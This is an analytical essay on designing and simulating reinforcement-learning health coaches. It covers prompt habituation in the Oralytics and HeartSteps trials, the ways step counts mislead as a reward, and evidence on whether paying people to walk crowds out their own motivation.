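In their simulator, habituation begins when a user crosses either of the thresholds above. The effect of messages is then multiplied by a fraction E for a week. If the user is still over a threshold at the end of the week, the effect is multiplied by E again. Otherwise it recovers completely. With E = 0.5, the effect falls to a half and then to a quarter if the coach keeps sending too many messages. With E = 0, the messages stop working.

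The researchers tested E = 0.8, 0.5 and 0. For each value, they tried a grid of penalties and simulated 100 trials with 72 users for each pair of penalties. They judged the results by actual brushing, without subtracting the penalty, for the average user and the 25th percentile.

An algorithm with no penalties for sending messages did worst in every test, and larger penalties worked better as habituation became more severe. With the mildest habituation (E = 0.8), however, average brushing was best when ξ₁, the penalty for messaging good brushers, was zero. Good brushers lost so little responsiveness that it was better to keep messaging them. Setting ξ₁ to zero also worked best at the 25th percentile, because those users so rarely brushed well that the penalty hardly ever applied to them.

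The tests show that a penalty can stop a bandit from sending too many prompts when users habituate as the designers expect, but not that real users habituate this way. The simulated users began to tire of messages at exactly the thresholds where the penalty began, which is about as favourable a test as the penalty could have. If real people become annoyed when prompted at 30% of opportunities, the penalty starts too late.

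A penalty on messages also doesn't help if the developer tunes it on simulated users who never tire. With E = 1, these users lose no responsiveness, so a penalty can only discourage useful messages and the best setting is zero. The finished coach would then still send too many prompts.

### What happened in the Oralytics trial

Researchers recruited 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles and ran the trial from September 2023 to July 2024. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, analysed 69 of them and found that the app had sent prompts at 34.3% of opportunities, or about 48 prompts per person over 70 days. The penalty may have limited the number of prompts, but the algorithm might also have sent few because they seemed to have little effect on brushing. The trial did not test a version without the penalty for comparison.

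In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether the algorithm had learned when prompts are useful. They re-simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no advantage in a given situation, and checked whether the algorithm's estimates from the real trial stood out from those in the simulations.

In two of the situations they highlight, the estimates did stand out. The algorithm learned to send a prompt in the evening to people who had been brushing for about 28 seconds, had received prompts at 20% of recent opportunities and had not opened the app the day before. It learned not to send one in the morning to people who had been brushing for about 100 seconds, had received prompts at 45% of recent opportunities and had opened the app. In a third situation, involving poor brushers who had received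 prompts at 45% of opportunities, the algorithm appeared to have learned that prompts help, but the re-simulations suggested this was luck.

The pattern is only weak evidence for habituation, the idea that prompts lose value when people have had many of them, because the two clear situations also differ in time of day, brushing quality and app use. The algorithm also learned from a reward that already included the penalty, so its tendency to prompt good brushers less often may partly reflect the designers' beliefs rather than the participants' behaviour.

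*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) notes that every participant received Oralytics, so there was no control group to test whether the app as a whole improves brushing. A follow-up randomised trial is under way. Decentrialz's registry listing, *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, gives a planned enrolment of 230 people and an end date of September 2027.

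### Too few prompts also cost something

This caution could produce coaches that leave people alone when they need help. StepCountJITAI's results support that concern. A correct message every fifth day yields about 1,760 steps in 50 days, compared with 1,900 from daily messages, even though the user stays responsive. If the user doesn't habituate at all, a coach that sends messages only every other day gives up half of the possible benefit. The mild case in the Oralytics tests also supports the concern.

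People who are doing badly lose the most when a coach is overcautious. In the Oralytics trial, the clearest sign that prompts worked came from poor brushers who had received few of them. A strict limit for everyone would spare good brushers some annoyance, but it would also withhold prompts that could help the people the app is mainly for. This is a reason to make the penalty for prompting depend on the person, as Oralytics does to some extent.

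A coach that sends no prompts also stops learning how people respond to them, which is one reason HeartSteps V2 sets a 10% minimum probability of sending one. But this minimum guarantees some unwanted messages for people who don't respond.

However, sending too few prompts is easier to correct than sending too many. A coach can send more next week, but it has no further chance once it has driven the user to delete the app. How much this matters depends on how often excessive prompting makes people leave, and neither the HeartSteps cost model nor the Oralytics simulator allows anyone to leave. Both could therefore underestimate the harm a prompt does. A developer who responds by raising the penalty would be guessing, with a real risk of setting it too high.

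Better timing can avoid part of the trade-off. Gullapalli and colleagues found that when a prompt and a brushing session fell in the same half-day, the prompt arrived after the brushing 47.6% of the time. When half-days without brushing are included, fewer than three in ten prompts came before a brushing session. The rest interrupted people without leading to brushing in that half-day. The app used the brushing times people gave at the start of the trial and never updated them.

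A simulator in which every prompt arrives at a useful moment would exaggerate the benefit of prompting, while a real user is interrupted whether or not the moment is useful. Gullapalli and colleagues built a method that repeatedly re-estimates when each person is likely to brush and schedules prompts to match. On data from the old trial, the method's prompt times fell shortly before brushing more often than the trial's fixed times did. The method is now part of an ongoing randomised trial, and the preliminary results agree with the earlier tests.

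## When does a higher step count stop meaning more or better activity?

A coach that sends a sensible number of prompts can still be rewarded for steps that do the user no good. Steps are a popular reward because a phone or wristband can count them easily, and because people who walk more tend to be healthier. *Low daily step count linked to dementia and stroke risks* (Sarwar, 2026) describes a study of a year's activity data from thousands of people. The least active group was more likely to have obesity, diabetes, high blood pressure and depression than the more active groups. Research by Vitality, an insurer that rewards its members for exercise, suggests that reaching 7,000 steps a day could cut the risk of cancer and diabetes by more than a third, Health & Protection reports.

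Illness and depression also keep people indoors, so these comparisons don't show how much of the difference is due to walking. An extra walk is still probably good for most inactive people, but a higher count does not always mean an extra walk. The sensor may have miscounted, someone may have put the tracker on a dog, the person may have been about to walk anyway, or the walk may have replaced a later one or a harder workout.

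### Steps that the sensor invents or misses

A wristband can count steps when its wearer folds laundry, and Fortune (2016) relayed reports that playing the piano and whisking cookie batter also add steps to a Fitbit.

Because the HeartSteps reward uses the logarithm of the step count, such errors change it most when the user is sitting still. If someone gestures during a phone call and their count goes from 10 to 40, the reward rises as much as it would from 1,000 to 4,000. Gestures at random times only add noise. But a notification makes people reach for their phones, and if that movement registers as a few steps, the coach gets a small reward for every prompt it sends to a seated user.

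A consistent error does little harm, because if a watch overcounts every walk by 10%, the best policy is still the best. *Put your money where your feet are*, a study of an app on which people bet that they will reach a step goal, reports that most tests of commercial trackers in everyday life found errors below 10%. Errors that depend on who is walking and how they walk are more serious. *Advancement in wrist worn physical activity trackers*, a systematic review, found errors from under 2% to over 26% in studies from 2015 to 2017, with many devices undercounting at low speeds.

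Step counts are least accurate for people who walk slowly or with support. In tests reported in *Wearable technology for mobility measurement in orthopedics and traumatology*, an Apple Watch typically missed 29% of steps at slow speed, and a Fitbit Charge 3 typically missed all of them. Özel, Yakşi and colleagues (2026), in *Why your smartwatch may be misleading your doctor*, tested an Apple Watch on 42 adults aged 51 to 80 and found that it severely undercounted steps when they used a rolling walker or pushed an oxygen cart, presumably because their hands stayed still. But the evidence on slow walking is mixed. *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring* cites one review in which devices overcounted below one metre per second and another in which a Fitbit One recorded no steps at less than half that speed.

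Suppose a patient with a leg injury takes a slow ten-minute walk after every prompt, but the watch records no steps. The coach will send fewer prompts because they appear not to work, even though the patient walks after each one. *Monitoring Steps and Heart Rate Using a Withings Smartwatch* raises a related concern that children with cancer may become discouraged if the watch undercounts their activity during rehabilitation. A simulator that records every step would show neither problem.

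### Walks that the coach did not cause

An office worker might sit at a desk at 2.30 pm and walk to the station at 5 pm. A suggestion makes some difference at either time.

| Half-hour | Steps without a prompt | Steps with a prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commute, 5 pm | 1,500 | 1,550 | 50 |
| Desk, 2.30 pm | 100 | 300 | 200 |

A coach that can send one prompt a day and is rewarded for the steps that follow it will choose 5 pm, when 1,550 steps follow, over 2.30 pm, when 300 do. A coach rewarded only for the steps the prompt adds will choose 2.30 pm. Over 90 days, the first coach is credited with 112,500 more steps than the second, but its user walks 13,500 fewer.

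HeartSteps avoids this mistake by counting the steps after every decision, including decisions to stay silent. The 1,500 commuting steps enter the total whether or not it sends a prompt, so they cancel out when the program compares its options. A developer who judges a coach by the steps that follow its prompts would still be misled.

The mistake would not show up in StepCountJITAI, because its baseline is so close to zero that the two rewards would favour nearly the same policy. Its simulated users lack a daily routine, which has nothing to do with motivation.

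Even with the right reward, the coach has to estimate the difference a prompt makes from data that never include the same half-hour both with and without one. The first HeartSteps trial sent prompts with a constant probability, so simply comparing averages was fair. In the second version, the probability depends on the user's situation, which makes that comparison misleading.

Suppose the program prompts the office worker with a probability of 80% during the commute and 20% at the desk, and records 100 half-hours of each, with the coin tosses falling exactly in proportion. The averages are:

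- with a prompt: (80 × 1,550 + 20 × 300) / 100 = 1,300 steps
- without a prompt: (20 × 1,500 + 80 × 100) / 100 = 380 steps

A prompt appears to add 920 steps, but most of those come from the walk to the station, and the true average effect is 125.

Liao and colleagues deal with this by action-centring. Write A for the action (1 for a prompt, 0 for silence) and π for the probability of prompting at that moment. In simplified form, their model is:

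reward = baseline + (A − π) × effect + noise

A equals 1 with probability π, so A − π averages zero in every situation. This makes it uncorrelated with anything determined before A is drawn, including whether the user is on the way to the station. The program's estimate of the effect can therefore be right on average even if its estimate of the baseline is badly wrong.

The office worker's data show this even with the crudest possible baseline, which is zero at all hours. The estimated effect is then the sum of (A − π) × steps, divided by the sum of (A − π)²:

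- commute: 80 × 0.2 × 1,550 − 20 × 0.8 × 1,500 = 800
- desk: 20 × 0.8 × 300 − 80 × 0.2 × 100 = 3,200
- sum of squares: 16 for each half-hour, 32 in all
- estimated effect: (800 + 3,200) / 32 = 125 steps

A good baseline is still useful because it removes noise and lets the program learn from fewer days of data. Liao and colleagues found that steps in the previous half-hour strongly predicted steps in the next half-hour, but did not clearly predict how many steps a suggestion would add. They therefore included recent steps in the baseline but not in the model of the suggestion's effect. A program that mistook a high expected step count for a large effect might mostly prompt people who were already walking.

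The method works only if the program randomizes its prompts. If the program always prompts during the commute, A − π is always zero then, and the data don't show what the user would have done without a prompt. The model of the effect also has to be roughly right. If the effect depends on the situation in a way the model leaves out, the program learns only an approximation.

Action-centring also doesn't show whether the extra steps are worthwhile. If prompts cause people to wave their arms and the tracker counts this as steps, random prompting will still accurately measure the effect on the step count.

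### Steps taken from another hour or another sport

Suppose someone takes a 1,500-step walk every evening, and a suggestion at 3 pm persuades them to take it then instead. This moves 1,500 steps from the evening to the half-hour after the suggestion. A coach that counts only that half-hour gets full credit, even though the person walked no more that day. The dosage penalty in HeartSteps V2 would account for little of the evening's loss, because it depends on recent suggestions and not on walks the user has already taken.

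A designer could count the whole day's steps instead, but daily totals are much noisier. If half-hour counts typically vary by 500 steps and daily counts by 3,000, detecting an effect of the same size takes (3,000 / 500)² = 36 times as many observations, and each day provides only one. A reasonable compromise is to train on half-hour counts and occasionally assign whole days at random to more or fewer prompts, to check that the daily total rises too.

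Sometimes the goal is to shift steps to a different time of day. Some HeartSteps V2 messages are meant to interrupt long sitting, and they succeed if someone takes a walk during an afternoon at a desk instead of in the evening.

Walking is more likely to do harm when it replaces harder exercise. An hour's cycling may register few steps and an hour's stroll about 6,000, so a coach rewarded for steps gains by persuading a user to stroll instead of cycle. Steps can dominate a reward scheme. Health & Protection reports that about 13% of Vitality's members earned points through steps alone, and 32% earned at least 90% of their points that way. Many of these members may have done no harder exercise before they joined, so the figures don't show that walking replaced it.

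One way to limit the incentive is to cap the points for steps, as Singapore's national scheme did. In 2017–18 it gave 10 points for 5,000 steps in a day, 25 for 7,500 and 40 for 10,000, according to *Hourly step recommendations to achieve daily goals for working and older adults*. It later stopped giving extra points above 5,000 steps. MustShareNews' *National Steps Challenge Will Make It Tougher To Earn Reward Points* reports that the change was meant to encourage more physical activity. In a related contest between districts, Singapore's Health Promotion Board scores moderate-to-vigorous activity separately from steps. A coach could use the same two measures, so that replacing a user's cycling with strolling would lower the activity score.

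### Steps that nobody walked

People have faked steps when a prize, a payment or a quota depended on them. Fortune, citing the Wall Street Journal, described office workers who won fitness contests by attaching trackers to power tools, ceiling fans and hamster wheels. A dog wearing a tracker can log 13,000 to 30,000 steps a day.

Insurers have seen the same behaviour. Discovery's *Enjoying rewards you didn’t earn?*, a page for members of the South African insurer's Vitality programme, criticises people who lie in bed waving an arm until they reach 10,000 steps, or strap their device to a child at a trampoline park. In China, Sixth Tone's *The Gadget That Boosts Your Step Count While You Nap* describes a cradle that swings a phone to produce 6,000 to 7,000 steps an hour. It cost between $3 and $9, and one seller reported over 25,000 sales in 30 days. Some buyers wanted rewards from financial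 apps, such as coffee coupons and tree-planting. Others wanted to top their friends' rankings or meet a university's requirement of 10,000 steps a day.

None of this shows how common faking is. *Health insurer bribes customers to exercise with an Apple Watch* reports a Vitality spokeswoman's statement that the vast majority of members who log activity for rewards do so within the rules. Vitality has an interest in saying so, but it may be right, and a small number of cheats can still distort an average.

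Suppose a developer compares a coach that pays for steps with one that only sends suggestions. Honest simulated users walk 700 extra steps a day for the money and 650 for the suggestions. Real users behave the same way, except that one in ten responds to the payments by putting their phone in a rocking cradle for an hour, which adds 6,500 steps for each of them.

| Extra steps per user per day | Payments | Suggestions |
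|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 700 | 650 |
| Recorded in real life | 1,280 | 650 |
| Walked in real life | 630 | 650 |

Payments lead to slightly more recorded steps than suggestions in the simulation, and would lead to many more in a real trial with the same trackers. But people actually walk more with the suggestions. If the reward is recorded steps, the only problem is the choice of reward, because payments score higher in both the simulation and the real trial. If the reward is actual walking, choosing payments is an exploit in the sense defined earlier.

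A simulated user who can fake steps would expose the problem, provided the developer also checks how far that user has walked. Unlike a wristband, a simulator can give this distance exactly.

Some schemes try to detect faked activity. The step-betting app StepBet flags suspicious counts and may ask the player for more data. *Nearly cheat-proof smartphone knows if you're faking activity* (2016) describes how researchers at Northwestern trained phones to recognise when someone is shaking the phone on the couch. A detector would need testing on people who limp or use walking aids, because it may wrongly flag their movements as fake, and they would then lose their reward. Detection will soon matter on a larger scale, as Britain's health service plans to reward people in 2027 for recording 30 minutes of walking a day, according to *The NHS will offer 'discounts and shopping vouchers' to use your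 phone* (Evans, 2026).

The routes to a higher count call for different additions to a simulator, and only some of the additions concern motivation:

| How the count rises | What the simulator needs to show it | Is a motivational reaction missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | A wristband that makes mistakes | No |
| Prompts before walks that would happen anyway | A baseline that varies during the day | No |
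| Steps moved from another hour | Less walking later, after a prompted walk | No |
| Easy steps in place of harder exercise | Other activities that compete for time | Only if the user switches because steps earn more |
| Faking | A way to raise the count without walking | Yes, the wish for the reward without the effort |

### The cost of being counted

Even people who actually walk every recorded step may enjoy walking less when they count their steps. In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification*, Etkin (2016) ran six experiments on colouring, walking and reading to test whether counting an activity makes it less enjoyable.

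In the first walking experiment, 95 students came to a lab in the morning and returned in the late afternoon. Etkin offered one group pedometers, and all but four students accepted. She asked those who accepted to check their pedometer several times during the day. The other group wore pedometers with the lid taped shut, supposedly to test the pedometers' comfort. Students who could see their count recorded more steps but enjoyed walking less, rating it 4.82 out of 7, compared with 5.33 in the other group.

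The second walking experiment, with 100 students, added a group who could choose whether to look at the count, and about 71% of them did. Enjoyment averaged 4.43 in this group and 4.47 among students told to look, compared with 5.21 among those with taped pedometers. Both groups who could see the count also felt less happy and satisfied at the end of the day and saw walking as more like work.

Etkin analysed the logarithm of the step counts, and the difference in the first walking experiment implies that a typical student who could see the count recorded about 2.6 times as many steps as one who could not. That gain is suspiciously large, and some of it may come from the devices. Students with taped lids could not see whether the pedometer had stopped counting, so they would not have known to adjust it.

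Reading was the only activity for which Etkin studied what happens after the counting stops. In one experiment, 236 adults read for eight minutes, some with a running page count, and then for two more minutes without it. While the count was visible, those who saw it read more pages than the others, unless they were also memorising a number. In the last two minutes, those who had seen the count read 3.75 pages, compared with 4.20 for those who had not.

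In another of Etkin's experiments, 27% of students who had been able to check a page count chose to continue reading, compared with 48% of the rest. Those percentages correspond to 9 and 16 students in groups of 33. An ordinary chi-squared test on these numbers gives a p-value of about 0.08, which is weaker evidence than the 0.041 Etkin reports.

Direct replications of the walking experiments are hard to find. Flora and Brown (2021), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, object that paying people to colour shapes for ten minutes or wear a pedometer for a day reveals little about activities they have chosen for themselves. They surveyed 34 keen cyclists and triathletes at a training camp in Mallorca and a triathlon club's awards banquet. Of these, 94% used a bike computer, and users on average thought it made cycling more enjoyable and interesting. The objection is fair, but the survey cannot refute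 Etkin, contrary to what Flora and Brown believe, because it would have missed anyone who gave up cycling after the numbers spoiled it for them.

The effect of counting probably depends on the activity and on why people do it. Jin, Halvari and colleagues, in *Self-tracking in effortful activities*, argue that counting gives people a sense of competence when the task is hard but cannot when it is easy. In their three experiments, tracking improved women's sense of competence and enjoyment more than men's.

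Etkin also found that describing reading as useful beforehand removed the loss of enjoyment. In another experiment with 300 people, a visible page count reduced enjoyment for those who were simply reading. It appeared to increase enjoyment for those told to read as many pages as possible, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Most people who install a walking coach have a goal, so they may enjoy having their steps counted. Someone who already likes an evening stroll has more enjoyment to lose. To represent both kinds of user, a simulator would need an enjoyment level that the visible count can raise or lower, depending on why the user walks. The simulation would also have to continue after the user takes the tracker off, because the students in Etkin's study walked more, at least as measured by the pedometer, while they could see the count.

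## When do payments and prizes look better in simulation than in life?

If counting steps can make a walk feel like work, paying for them might do so even more. Payments get most people moving while they last, and a simulator is likely to predict this correctly. It is more likely to be wrong about the months after the payments end, when crowding-out may leave real people walking less than if nobody had paid them.

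### Ninety days of payments

Suppose a woman walks 2,000 steps a day because she wants to, and a payment from her coach adds another 800. Each paid day erodes the 2,000 by 1%, and she never recovers what she loses. After n paid days, her own motivation produces 2,000 × 0.99^n steps a day. Her total over 90 days is:

90 × 800 + 2,000 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^90) ≈ 72,000 + 117,900 = 189,900 steps

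| | No payment | Payment, with erosion | Payment, simulated without erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps on day 1 | 2,000 | 2,780 | 2,800 |
| Steps on day 90 | 2,000 | 1,609 | 2,800 |
| Total for days 1 to 90 | 180,000 | 189,900 | 252,000 |
| Steps on day 91, without payment | 2,000 | 809 | 2,000 |

Over the 90 days, she walks 9,900 more steps with payment than without it, although from day 51 she walks fewer than 2,000 steps a day even while being paid. After the payments stop, she walks about 1,190 fewer steps a day than if the coach had never paid her, so the gain is gone by the ninth day after they end.

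A simulator without erosion overstates the gain from payments more than sevenfold. It still ranks the two policies correctly over 90 days, so payment is not an exploit as defined earlier. Payment becomes an exploit over 180 days when payments are made only in the first 90. The simulator then predicts 432,000 steps with payments and 360,000 without, but she would walk only about 262,700 with them.

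Adding erosion doesn't help a developer who stops the simulation on day 90, because payment is still ahead on that day. A longer run doesn't fully solve the problem either if the coach can choose which days to pay for. Payments do the least damage near the end, when few days remain for the user to lose steps, so the best plan is to pay only on the last 50 days. In a year-long simulation, that means paying from day 316, for a gain of about 18,200 steps. A real user would lose that gain within 24 days of the last payment.

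One remedy is to credit the coach for the motivation the user still has at the end. Paying the user only on the last day adds 780 steps that day but leads to 20 fewer steps on every later day, so the credit has to cover at least 39 later days to cancel the gain.

Some coaches have a discount factor γ instead of an end date. For one that decides once a day, the two simplest policies are worth:

- always paying: 800 / (1 − γ) + 1,980 / (1 − 0.99γ)
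- never paying: 2,000 / (1 − γ)

Always paying wins by 106,400 to 100,000 when γ = 0.98 (an effective horizon of 50 days), but never paying wins by 200,000 to 179,500 when γ = 0.99 (100 days). The two policies break even at a horizon of 66 days. A coach with a shorter horizon would keep paying indefinitely, and after a year its user would be walking about 850 steps a day.

### Why might payment reduce motivation?

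The 1% in this example is invented. Researchers also disagree about why payment would reduce motivation at all. *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (2013) lists several rival theories, and according to some of them, rewards can strengthen people's own motivation under the right conditions.

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan based self-determination theory on people's need to feel that they choose what they do and are good at it. A reward weakens the sense of choice when it feels like control and strengthens the sense of competence when it works as feedback. The same payment could therefore be harmful if people see it as a wage but helpful if they see it as a mark of progress.

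The overjustification account assumes that people partly infer their motives from their own behaviour. A man who walks every evening without pay concludes that he likes walking. If he earns $2 each time, the money is enough to explain why he walks, and he may conclude that he does it for the money. This can only happen if he knows about the reward before he sets out.

In economists' signalling accounts, an offer of payment conveys information. If a coach starts to pay for walks, the user may infer that walking is a chore, or that the coach expects them to give up. Payment can also change how an activity looks to others. For example, a volunteer who takes a commission may no longer seem generous. *When and Why Incentives (Don’t) Work to Modify Behavior* argues that if a payment is too small, the change in how people see the task can outweigh the money. A larger payment may work at first but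 still weaken people's own motivation, which becomes apparent when the payments end.

Applied to a walking coach, the accounts lead to roughly these predictions about the user's own motivation:

| Reward | Self-determination theory | Overjustification | Signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash promised for walking | Falls if the offer feels controlling | Falls, because the money explains the walk | Falls if the offer makes walking seem a chore |
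| Points | Rises if they feel like feedback, falls if they feel like pressure | Falls only if the user starts walking for the points | Changes little unless the points can buy something |
| Praise | Rises, unless the praise sounds like pressure | Changes little, since few people walk in order to hear it | Rises if the user believes the praise |
| Surprise reward | Changes little | Changes little, because the user walked without expecting it | Changes little until the user comes to expect it |

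Surprise rewards look safe under every account, but a coach can hardly build a programme on them, because users come to expect a reward that arrives every Friday.

The accounts differ more in how quickly motivation would change. Constant pressure might reduce motivation gradually, as in the 90-day example. If people infer their motives from what they do, a few weeks of unpaid walks should restore some of the lost motivation. If people take the offer as bad news about walking, their motivation could fall that same day and stay lower after the payments stop.

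A short simulation misses the loss of motivation only if the loss is gradual. If the woman's own motivation fell from 2,000 steps to 809 on the first day, she would walk 1,609 steps a day with payments, and even a one-week simulation would show that they reduce her walking. If she also regained more than about 12% of the remaining shortfall each day after the payments stopped, paying her for 90 days would increase her total steps.

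### What did the experiments find?

In a typical psychology experiment on rewards, some participants receive a reward for an activity such as solving puzzles, and others do it without one. The experimenter then withdraws the reward, lets everyone do as they like, and records how long they continue the activity. Psychologists call this free-choice behaviour and use it to measure intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake.

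Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, combined 128 studies. They expressed each effect as d, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups in standard deviations. For free-choice behaviour, they found:

- d = −0.40 for rewards for taking part
- d = −0.36 for rewards for finishing the task
- d = −0.28 for rewards for doing well

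At d = −0.36, the average rewarded person continues for less time than about 64% of unrewarded people. Rewards reduced self-reported interest by less, with d = −0.15 for rewards for taking part and −0.17 for rewards for finishing. Positive feedback increased free-choice behaviour, as self-determination theory predicts for praise.

These results contradicted a 1994 meta-analysis by Cameron and Pierce, who had concluded that the harm was limited and easy to prevent. *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues* defended their position with a new analysis that separated interesting tasks from dull ones. Rewards increased free-choice behaviour on dull tasks. On interesting tasks, they did harm when people expected a tangible reward that depended only loosely on how well they did. When the reward depended closely on performance, motivation stayed the same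 or rose. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) replied in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* that the 1994 analysis was seriously flawed and its conclusions were wrong.

Both sides find that praise helps, and that promising people money just for taking part can reduce their interest in an enjoyable task. They disagree about paying people for reaching a standard, which is how most step schemes work. If a coach pays $1 for a day with 7,000 steps, the 1999 results suggest some loss of motivation and the critics' results suggest none. The critics' distinction between dull and interesting tasks also matters, because many people who install a walking coach don't enjoy walking much to begin with, so payment has little enjoyment to reduce.

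These experiments can't provide the daily rate of motivation loss that a simulator needs. They typically pay people once for an activity that is new to them and observe them for minutes, whereas a coach might pay for walks every day for months.

In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found that people who were paid more performed better than those who were paid less, but that some paid groups did worse than people who received nothing. In one experiment, students collected donations for charity. Some were unpaid, and others received 1% or 10% of what they collected, from a separate fund. The unpaid students collected 55% more than the 1% group and 9% more than the 10% group, according to *impact of financial incentives*, a summary on the finance forum QuantNet.

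If walkers reacted like these students, a simulator could be wrong about payments from the first day. In a simulator where more money always produces more steps, a coach might find that a few cents a day is the cheapest way to get some improvement, when real people would walk less for a few cents than for no payment. The effect may be weaker for walkers, though, because payment takes away charity collectors' satisfaction in doing a good deed for free, and people walking for their own health have less of that satisfaction to lose.

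Gneezy and Rustichini also studied parents who collected their children late from day care. Six of ten centres in Haifa introduced a fine for lateness and later removed it, while the other four never had one, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of the study. *A Fine Is a Price* reports that significantly more parents came late after the fine began, and that lateness did not fall when it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine changed what parents knew about their arrangement with the centre. Parents who had learned that lateness cost only a few shekels would still know this after the fine was removed.

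The study is about a penalty at ten day-care centres, so it provides little evidence about how much people would walk after a reward. But it does show that an incentive's effects can remain after the incentive ends. A simulator that resets its users on the day of the last payment leaves out this possibility.

Promberger and Marteau (2013), in *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation*, compared psychological and economic studies to see whether they give reason to expect payments to crowd out motivation for health behaviour. They found strong evidence in the psychological studies that tangible rewards undermine motivation, but for simple tasks. Regular exercise takes more effort than a puzzle, and its benefits come later. Trials that pay people to exercise are therefore better evidence for a coach, provided the researchers keep measuring after the payments stop.

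### What happens when step payments stop?

One large trial found a result that looks like crowding-out. TRIPPA, described in *Effectiveness of activity trackers with and without incentives to increase physical activity* (Finkelstein, Haaland and colleagues, 2016), randomly assigned 800 employees of 13 organisations in Singapore to four groups. One group received no tracker. The others received a Fitbit, either alone, with cash for steps, or with charity donations for steps. A week with at least 50,000 steps earned S$15, and a week with at least 70,000 earned S$30. The payments lasted six months.

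The researchers measured activity with a separate sealed device when the payments ended and again six months later. Their main outcome was minutes per week of moderate or vigorous activity, counting only activity that lasted at least ten minutes at a time. The table shows the difference from the group without a tracker.

| Group | At 6 months, when payments ended | At 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker alone | +16 (not significant) | +37 |
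| Tracker and charity donations | +21 | +32 |
| Tracker and cash | +29 | +15 (not significant) |

At 12 months, the cash group was active for 23 fewer minutes a week than the group with only a tracker (95% confidence interval 4 to 42). A developer who simulated only the six months of payments would have chosen cash and missed this later shortfall. Finkelstein and colleagues concluded that cash incentives would probably have to continue long term to avoid an undermining effect when they end. People who had earned money for charity kept their full advantage over the group without a tracker.

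The tracker-only group also received S$4 a week for taking part, regardless of steps. Because the comparison is between payment for steps and a small payment for participation, it is a good test of whether tying money to the activity does harm.

This result calls for some caution. The cash group ended up no less active than people who never had a tracker, so payment did not push their activity below normal. Much of the gap at 12 months comes from the tracker-only group, whose advantage over the group without trackers more than doubled after the main part of the trial ended, for reasons that aren't clear. The main outcomes were activity and health, so the trial can't show that people lost interest in walking, and some may have stopped using a tracker that no longer earned them anything.

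Pooled trial results show that activity on average stays higher after payments end. *Financial incentives for physical activity in adults*, by Mitchell, Orstad and colleagues, reviewed 23 trials published between 2012 and 2018. In the 12 trials that the reviewers could combine, payments of about $1.40 a day added 607 steps a day. In the nine of these that also counted steps after payments ended, people who had been paid still walked 514 more steps a day than the comparison groups.

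Salmani, Prapavessis and colleagues (2025) updated that review under the same title, with 29 trials and 9,604 participants. Payments added 1,128 steps a day in 15 trials. After payments stopped, the difference was 573 steps a day in the five trials with suitable data (95% confidence interval 124 to 1,022). With the older trials included, the difference was 973 steps during payment and 609 afterwards. Only some of the trials continued to count steps after payments stopped, so these results don't show that people keep half of the gain.

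Counting successful trials gives a gloomier impression. Only four of 18 trials in the older review found a clear benefit after payments ended, and three of eight in the newer one. Small trials often miss a modest benefit that shows up when reviewers combine them. In addition, three of the newer review's eight trials had found no benefit during the payments, so they had nothing to sustain. One of these was a Swiss trial with 282 people whose published title warns of an "unexpected downside" of paying people to walk. Payment raised activity in the other five, and in three of them the increase outlasted it:

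- a year-long trial called BE ACTIVE, with 1,068 people at high risk of heart disease, whose activity was still higher 26 weeks later
- a 12-week trial with 180 US veterans, still positive four weeks later
- a two-week trial with 489 people in the US, still positive one week later.

BE ACTIVE is the most impressive trial because of its size and length. But BE ACTIVE and the veterans' trial also turned walking into a game for some participants, so the money may not explain all of the effect.

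In one case, gym attendance also stayed higher after payments ended. *The impact of financial incentives on physical activity for employees*, a review of workplace schemes, describes a programme that paid $10 per gym visit for eight weeks. Afterwards, gym use was 9.3 percentage points higher among existing members than in a comparison group and 3.6 points higher among people who had not been members.

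In other studies, the benefit faded. *Effect of Different Financial Incentive Structures on Promoting Physical Activity Among Adults* reports a randomised trial in which a 20-fold increase in incentives for two weeks added 135 steps a day, with no significant difference over the next three weeks. *The Impact of Financial Incentives on Physical Activity* (2020) reviewed 51 trials with 17,773 participants and, according to Salmani and colleagues, found only a small and uncertain effect after payments ended. A summary by BHRU, a health-behaviour research group at Cambridge, describes a 2015 meta-analysis of incentives for several health habits in which benefits lasted three months at most, and only for stopping smoking. Crowding-out requires people to end up worse off than if they had never been paid, so a return to the starting point doesn't qualify.

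Reducing payments may also do less damage than stopping them. *Reduction of Financial Health Incentives and Changes in Physical Activity* followed users of an app that had paid for steps for more than a year and then cut the cost of its rewards by 90%. Over the next eight weeks, users walked about 100 to 300 fewer steps a day, compared with an estimated gain of 900 from their first year with the app. The study had no randomised comparison group, and the remaining 10% of the rewards may have kept some people going.

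In Western University's *study cents make sense for physical activity* (2019), Mitchell said that the trials contradict the prevailing belief that rewards undermine people's motivation to be active. He had a financial interest in that conclusion because he advised, and held stock options in, a company that made an app with incentives. He is also an author of the 2025 update. The step counts support him on activity, but they don't measure motivation, and someone might keep walking out of habit while enjoying it less.

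The trials also give a rough check on the 90-day example. In that example, the woman walks 1,190 fewer steps a day after payments end than if she had never received them, while the combined trials found that people walked several hundred more. Erosion of 1% a day is far too high for an average participant, and a developer who built that rate into a simulator would reject payments that help people. Even a simulator whose users go straight back to their old routine may undervalue payments, since it leaves out any habit people form while earning them.

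An average can hide losses among people who already liked walking. Sixteen of the 29 trials in the newer review involved people with a chronic disease, and Salmani and colleagues suggest that they may have had more room to improve. *Don't pay the highly motivated too much* (Dorner and Lancsar, 2023) describes an experiment designed around the idea that crowding-out is more likely when motivation starts high. If that is right, a coach that pays everyone could raise the average while making walking less enjoyable for the users who liked it most.

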